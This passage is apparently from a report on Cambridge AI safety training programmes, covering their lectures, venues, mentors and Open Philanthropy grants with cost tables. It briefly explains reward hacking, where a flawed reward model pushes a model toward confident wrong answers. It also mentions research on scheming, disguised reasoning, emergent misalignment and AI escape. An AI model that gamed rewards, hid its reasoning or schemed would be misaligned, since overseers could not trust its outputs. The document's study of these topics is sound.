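Most of the teaching goes from Meridian to the University. In 2025 Meridian and C2D3, the University's centre for data-driven discovery, twice ran a sixteen-lecture course called Language Models and Intelligent Agentic Systems. According to Meridian Cambridge, Edward James Young, Jason R. Brown and Lennie Wells wrote and gave the lectures. C2D3's notice for the second run lists Brown under Computer Science and Wells under what is evidently the department of pure mathematics and mathematical statistics.

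Young and Brown are almost certainly the EJY and JRB who supervised the MARS paper on manipulation. Young would then also be the EJY who supervised the paper on models' written reasoning. MARS therefore relied more on Cambridge researchers in 2025 than the 2026 notices suggest. CAISH's advert for the third round also listed the University of Cambridge and Redwood Research among the places where earlier mentors had worked.

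According to C2D3, the first run of the course took place at the Centre for Mathematical Sciences from 28 April to 2 June 2025, with three lectures a week at 11.30 am. Most Cambridge undergraduates sit their exams that term. The second run was probably easier to attend, with lectures in the Engineering Department on Tuesdays and Thursdays at 5 pm from 14 October to 4 December.

The first seven lectures explained how developers build a language model and turn it into an agent. Four more covered how such systems behave and how their behaviour can go wrong, and the last five dealt with testing, control, the organisations in the field and the future of the technology.

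The later lectures depended on the earlier ones. Lecture 6 covered reward modelling, in which developers train a second model to predict how people would rate an answer, then use its predictions to reward the first model. Suppose the second model gives a correct answer 7 out of 10 and a long, confident, wrong answer 9, although a careful reader would give the wrong one 3. Training will then push the first model towards long, confident, wrong answers. This is an example of reward hacking, a subject of lecture 9. Someone who understood lecture 6 could see that it happens without any person or model intending to deceive.

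The lecturers designed the course for people in universities and industry who had already taken an introductory course in machine learning or statistics. They expected listeners to know about backpropagation, which CAISH had taught at its 2023 camps, so a beginner straight from the Fast-Track might have struggled. Meridian also offered problem sheets, according to its registration page, *Language Models and Intelligent Agentic Systems Course*. C2D3 called the first run popular, but neither C2D3 nor Meridian has said how many people came or how many were students.

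Neither of them mentioned an exam or credit towards a degree, so Cambridge students almost certainly took the course on top of their normal work. Without credit, Meridian could admit people from industry and probably did not need a faculty to approve the syllabus. But students who get no marks have little reason to finish problem sheets, and most participants in the 2021 seminar had skipped their exercises too.

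Meridian could run the course without the University's help. The recordings of the first run are online, and at least two of the lecturers seem to have worked with CAISH already. But Meridian would have to find another lecture room and do without C2D3's publicity, and it was the University that brought the lecturers to Cambridge.

### Rooms and the Cambridge name

Small events don't need University rooms. On Meridian Cambridge's autumn 2025 calendar, the weekly co-working sessions were in Meridian's own office and some of the socials were in a taproom. Larger events are harder to hold outside the University because somebody would have to pay for a commercial venue. More than 85 people signed up for a talk in the Engineering Department by Bronson Schoen and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research about training a model not to scheme. The UK AI Forum organised the talk and also put on talks at St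 John's College.

Colleges have also provided bedrooms. ERA housed its 2024 fellows together at Emmanuel College, where participants in the January 2023 programming camp had also stayed. This works best in the summer, when most undergraduates are away. ERA's winter rounds fall in term, when colleges have few rooms to spare, and its winter 2027 fellows will have to find their own accommodation.

ERA would find the Cambridge name harder to give up. It calls its programme the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, and it lists the University of Cambridge first when telling applicants where its mentors come from, ahead of the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. Two of the sixteen mentors it listed in 2024 came from the University. C2D3's *ERA*, a page on a University website, advertised the summer 2026 round as a fellowship "at Cambridge, UK". The fellowship is in the city, but an applicant abroad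 could easily take this to mean the University. The same fellowship in a less famous city would probably get fewer applications, at least until its alumni were better known.

### Students and degrees

CAISH needs Cambridge students more than ERA does. They are the main audience for its courses, and some help to run it through its student committee. MARS could carry on with participants from elsewhere, but an in-person introductory course in Cambridge could not. On the Students' Union website, CAISH says that it brings together "students, researchers, and professionals", and the listing puts it in front of newcomers looking for something to join. CAISH could do without the listing, since it can also reach students through departments, as it did when Dollman wrote to the University of Florida.

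ERA recruits few fellows from the University, but two of the eleven people on ERA's programmes team are studying there. One of them, the office manager Libby Simmons, is taking the same master's degree that Charnock took.

Neither organisation can award a doctorate, the usual way into an academic research career. Someone who wants one after MARS or ERA needs a university supervisor interested in AI safety. Krueger used to be the obvious choice in Cambridge for a technical researcher, but students who want to work with him now have to apply to Montreal. Students can still combine a Cambridge doctorate with AI safety research. Slater divided his time between CFI and the departments of psychology and engineering, and Puria Radmard, another of ERA's 2025 fellows, was doing a PhD in computational neuroscience. Both seem to have worked on AI safety while based mainly in another subject.

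ERA's Research Scholars programme, a funded extension for its best fellows, gives them some of the research time that a doctorate would, but not the degree, which most university posts require.

### What mentors gain and what limits them

Radmard's career also shows that these organisations can let young researchers lead a team years earlier than they could expect to in academia. He is a principal investigator at Meridian, in charge of a research project, which is a role universities normally keep for established staff. He co-leads a team that studies whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it really reaches its answers, and the UK AI Security Institute funds the team's work on models that disguise their reasoning.

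A MARS mentor spends roughly 20 hours on a round and in return gets several hundred hours of a team's help with a question the mentor chooses.

Mentoring benefits doctoral students more than lecturers. Doctoral students need experience of supervising, and the £40 an hour that CERI paid in 2022 is good money on a student's income. The University expects lecturers to do research and to teach and supervise its own students, and time spent on an outside programme counts towards none of these unless it leads to a good paper. That may be why none of the Cambridge mentors on ERA's lists was a lecturer or professor, though law teachers from two American universities mentored for ERA in 2024.

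But doctoral students finish and leave, so the programmes have to keep finding new mentors. Both recruit them openly. In its call for summer 2025, ERA invited anyone interested to send their name, email address and research area, and CAISH has a similar but longer form.

The few who are willing can end up with a lot of work. In 2023 Bradley was working on his doctorate, had a research job at EleutherAI, mentored for ERA, and supervised projects for CAISH and for Cambridge master's students. The master's projects would normally have counted towards a degree, but CAISH participants got no credit for theirs.

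A department could accept a MARS project as a master's dissertation. Students would then get credit for work they now do in their spare time, and their supervisors' hours would count as teaching. No Cambridge department seems to have done this. One obstacle is that examiners have to mark each student separately, while a MARS team of two to four people normally produces one paper.

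## Who pays

All the grants that can be confirmed for the Cambridge programmes come from one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants that others fund. For most of its history its main donor was Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference website. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both publish their grants, so the same grant often appears on both websites.

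### The confirmed grants

The table gives the latest known amount for each grant. Where Open Philanthropy stated the amount only in dollars, the pound figure is an estimate based on the exchange rate at the time.

| Date | Recipient | Pounds | Dollars | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | CERI | About £390,000 | $509,543 | Summer research programme on existential risks |
| Probably 2022 or early 2023 | Cambridge Effective Altruism | £21,200 | $25,239 | Cambridge AI Safety Labs |
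| January 2023 | ERA | £661,720 | $822,620 | 2023 fellowship |
| December 2023 | CERI | £24,551 | $31,263 | Student group expenses |
| Early 2024 | ERA | £611,738 | $767,585 | 2024 fellowship, on AI only |
| September 2024 | Meridian | £717,807 | $957,080 | Events, programmes, office and salaries for three years |
| By May 2025 | CAISH | £298,384 | About $380,000 | Events, programmes, retreats and salaries |
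| 2025 | ERA | £1,876,458 | $2,344,072 | Two fellowships and a conference |
| Probably 2025 | Meridian | About £300,000 | $396,000 | One research project |

The nine grants add up to about £4.9 million, or $6.2 million. More than 70% of that went to the fellowship that CERI started and ERA took over. The largest grant, Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025*, is three times the size of the one before it, but it paid for two fellowships and a conference on technical AI governance.

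The smallest grant, from Open Philanthropy, funded a programme of several weeks that paired students with experienced supervisors, much as MARS later did. It went to Cambridge Effective Altruism, the company now called Meridian Impact. Meridian's research grant, which Good Ventures also lists, went to Daniel Tan and collaborators to extend a paper on emergent misalignment, the general misbehaviour a model can show after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The money came from a call for technical AI safety research, probably the $40 million one for which Meridian had helped people write proposals.

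The table leaves out grants to individuals, which would not appear under CAISH's name. Erlebach, for example, told her would-be successors to apply for personal funding.

### Amounts that changed later

Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub — Operating Costs* contains a mistake. Since an update in May 2025, it has listed the grant as £298,384, or "approximately $589,903", which implies an exchange rate of $1.98 to the pound, last seen in 2008. Before the update, Open Philanthropy had given £164,884, or $209,765, at a normal rate of $1.27.

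The new dollar figure is $380,138 higher than the old one. That difference equals £298,384 at about $1.27 to the pound, so somebody evidently added the dollar value of £298,384 to the old figure. If CAISH received two separate grants, the addition was correct, and the pound figure is incomplete and should be £463,268. If Open Philanthropy instead increased one grant to £298,384, the dollar figure counts the original money twice.

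The second explanation is more likely because the two pound figures differ by exactly £133,500, although neither is round. A top-up of that amount would explain the difference, which would be an odd coincidence if the budgets were unrelated. The table therefore uses £298,384. If this is wrong, CAISH received about £165,000 more.

ERA's 2024 grant has a similar mistake. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* converts £809,000 to $832,814, whereas Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* gives $1,015,101, which fits the exchange rate. The dates also seem to differ, with Good Ventures giving January 2024 and Open Philanthropy, in a later entry, April.

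Three of the grants shrank after Open Philanthropy first published them.

| Grant | First published | Later amount | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, 2023 | £815,760 | £661,720 | −19% |
| ERA, 2024 | £809,000 | £611,738 | −24% |
| CERI student group, 2023 | £39,270 | £24,551 | −37% |
| CAISH | £164,884 | £298,384 | +81% |

Open Philanthropy first announced the 2023 fellowship grant at the higher amount. The lower amount, given in Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge Fellowship (2023)*, dates from April 2025. Open Philanthropy revised the 2024 grant in the same month, according to Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship*. The student group's grant was originally £39,270 and fell in September 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Student Group Expenses*.

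None of these entries includes a reason. Most likely, the recipients spent less than they had budgeted and either returned the rest or had it deducted. If so, ERA underspent by about £351,000 over two years. Anyone who added up its grants before April 2025 would have got a noticeably higher total.

### How much comes from one source

All the confirmed grants came from Open Philanthropy, but the organisations probably have other income. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, while private donors and companies can give money without disclosing it. Meridian has at least one other funder, the UK AI Security Institute, which pays for some of the research that Puria Radmard's team does there.

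Meridian's balance sheet also suggests that it has other funding. CorpSignals lists its current assets as £2,985,523. Current assets are mostly cash and money due within a year, before subtracting what the company owes. The figure comes from the accounts for the year to September 2024 or the year after, since Companies House had the 2024 accounts on file and expected the next set by 30 June 2026. The confirmed grants to Meridian, CAISH and Cambridge Effective Altruism total about £1.34 million. Even if the company had spent none of that, about £1.6 million must have come from elsewhere.

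Some of it could be older grants to EA Cambridge. Some could belong to other people, because Meridian has offered to act as fiscal sponsor for researchers, and money it holds for them would appear on its balance sheet. ERA's 2025 grant alone would more than fill the gap, but nothing public shows that Meridian holds ERA's money. The full accounts might not settle this, because British law lets a company this small leave its income out of its published accounts. ERA has no known company of its own, so it has no accounts to look up.

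Some of the same donors also fund AI research at the University. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave the University's AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme $280,000 in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI*. In April 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the University $250,000 over four years for machine-learning research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*. Neither grant went to the training programmes, but both funded the kind of research from which the programmes recruit mentors.

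### What one fellow costs

ERA's 2023 fellowship is the easiest to cost, because one grant paid for one cohort of known size.

1. The revised grant was £661,720 and there were 31 fellows, so the cost per fellow was about £21,300. At the amount first published, it would have been £26,300.
2. The fellowship lasted eight weeks, which makes about £2,670 a week. That is more than Anthropic's weekly pay for fellows in Britain in 2026, although only part of ERA's money reached the fellows.
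3. Each fellow earned £4,800 in total, or 22% of the cost.
4. If Rethink Priorities, then ERA's fiscal sponsor, charged its usual starting rate of 14%, that took another £3,000 per fellow.
5. The remaining £13,500 or so had to cover rooms, food, travel, mentors, events, ERA's own staff and seven research managers.

The calculation leaves out any money from other donors, the unpaid help of University researchers and the hours that more than 600 applicants spent on their forms. But it counts the whole grant as spending on the fellows, including work by ERA's staff that may have benefited later rounds.

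The 2024 cohort cost almost the same, at £21,800 for each of 28 fellows. The cost per fellow under the 2025 grant is less certain. If its two fellowships were those of summer 2025 and winter 2026, it paid for 56 people at about £33,500 each. Some of the increase went on the conference, and some probably on a larger staff.

Open Philanthropy also funded a similar programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — 2025 Summer Fellowship* lists $350,000 for "up to 15 fellows". That is about $23,300 per fellow if all 15 places were filled, or $29,200 if only 12 were, compared with $26,500 for ERA in 2023. The comparison shows only that ERA's costs were not unusual.

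The most important figure for a funder would be the cost of each additional person working in the field. If a fellowship adds one such person for every five fellows, as in the invented example of applicants who narrowly missed a place, each cost about £107,000 at 2023 costs. If most of those people took jobs that other candidates would have filled, and the real gain was one person for every fifteen fellows, each cost about £320,000. Outsiders cannot tell whether the fellowship is good value without knowing how many people it really adds.

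### What dependence on one funder can do

A funder can influence research topics without asking, because applicants propose what they expect it to pay for. ERA's 2023 grant was for research on existential risks. Its 2024 grant was for research on AI, and ERA dropped the other subjects that year. The timing is weak evidence of the funder's influence, because ERA gave its own reasons for the change and a grant's stated purpose normally follows the application. ERA also sent applicants interested in other risks to the University of Chicago. Open Philanthropy later gave that programme $244,728 for 2025, so it probably did not want students to study only AI.

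Continuity is a more practical worry. Each of the fellowship's first three grants paid for a single summer, so ERA could not be sure of the next round until another grant arrived, which makes it hard to keep good research managers. Meridian's three-year grant allowed it to plan further ahead, but runs out in about September 2027. Meridian employs CAISH's staff, so both would be in trouble if the funder lost interest in training programmes. If Open Philanthropy does reclaim unspent money, its recipients also cannot save in good years for bad ones.

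Independence suffers when one organisation has several roles. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for Meridian, then judged the proposals researchers wrote during a week Meridian ran in 2025. Catherine Brewer, a former fellow, now works for Coefficient Giving. These overlaps are not improper, and a small field will always have them. But a young researcher who thinks Coefficient Giving has the wrong priorities has a reason to keep quiet, since it could decide on their next grant.

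### Does the money steer students?

In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that Open Philanthropy had helped fund AI safety groups at Stanford and other American universities. Critics objected that a few rich donors were teaching talented students to fear hypothetical rogue machines while AI systems were already doing harm, for example by discriminating against people. Open Philanthropy answered that those harms deserved a response too, but said it had focused on the more speculative risks because others were neglecting them. It compared this to its work on pandemics before Covid-19.

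Organisers have usually replied that students come to them already worried. The survey from Cambridge's 2021 seminar gives this some support, since the average respondent recalled that before the course they were already more likely than not to enter the field. But far more respondents had become more worried about AI than less worried. Good arguments for concern would produce this result, and so would readings that mainly presented one side; the survey cannot distinguish the two.

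Funding can also affect what students work on without changing their minds, by making some subjects more affordable. A student interested in discrimination by algorithms could take the University's master's in the ethics of AI, which charges fees. One who wants to study how a misaligned system might escape its developers can apply to ERA, which will pay £10,000 for ten weeks. The funder's reply is still reasonable up to a point, because a grant-maker that thinks a subject is neglected will inevitably make it more attractive.

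ERA seems to interpret its subject fairly loosely. Jacob Schaal's project on which jobs AI could automate and a later one on British labour policy have little to do with extinction. But an applicant who rejects the idea of catastrophic AI risk would struggle to write a convincing proposal, and would probably not apply.

### Funding in 2026

Coefficient Giving now runs 13 funds for particular causes, which other donors can join, according to Longterm Wiki. The money may therefore come from more people than it used to, but one organisation's staff will still decide who gets it, so this adds less to the Cambridge programmes' independence than it might seem to.

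Other funders of AI safety have grown. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20–40 million in 2026 and that Macroscopic Ventures, another grant-maker, plans to give $100 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024. Longview isn't wholly separate from the main funder, Open Philanthropy, which gave it nearly $16 million towards its running costs in October 2024.

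ERA now needs more money than any one of its early grants provided. Stipends of £10,000 each for the 30 to 35 fellows in its winter 2027 round will cost £300,000 to £350,000. That is about half of its 2024 grant, and it excludes staff pay. If the 2025 grant covered summer 2025 and winter 2026, ERA must have found more money for the summer 2026 round and the one that starts in January. No public record of a 2026 grant to ERA, CAISH or Meridian has been found, but some earlier grants took months to appear in the database, and Open Philanthropy revised the amounts of others more than a year after awarding them.
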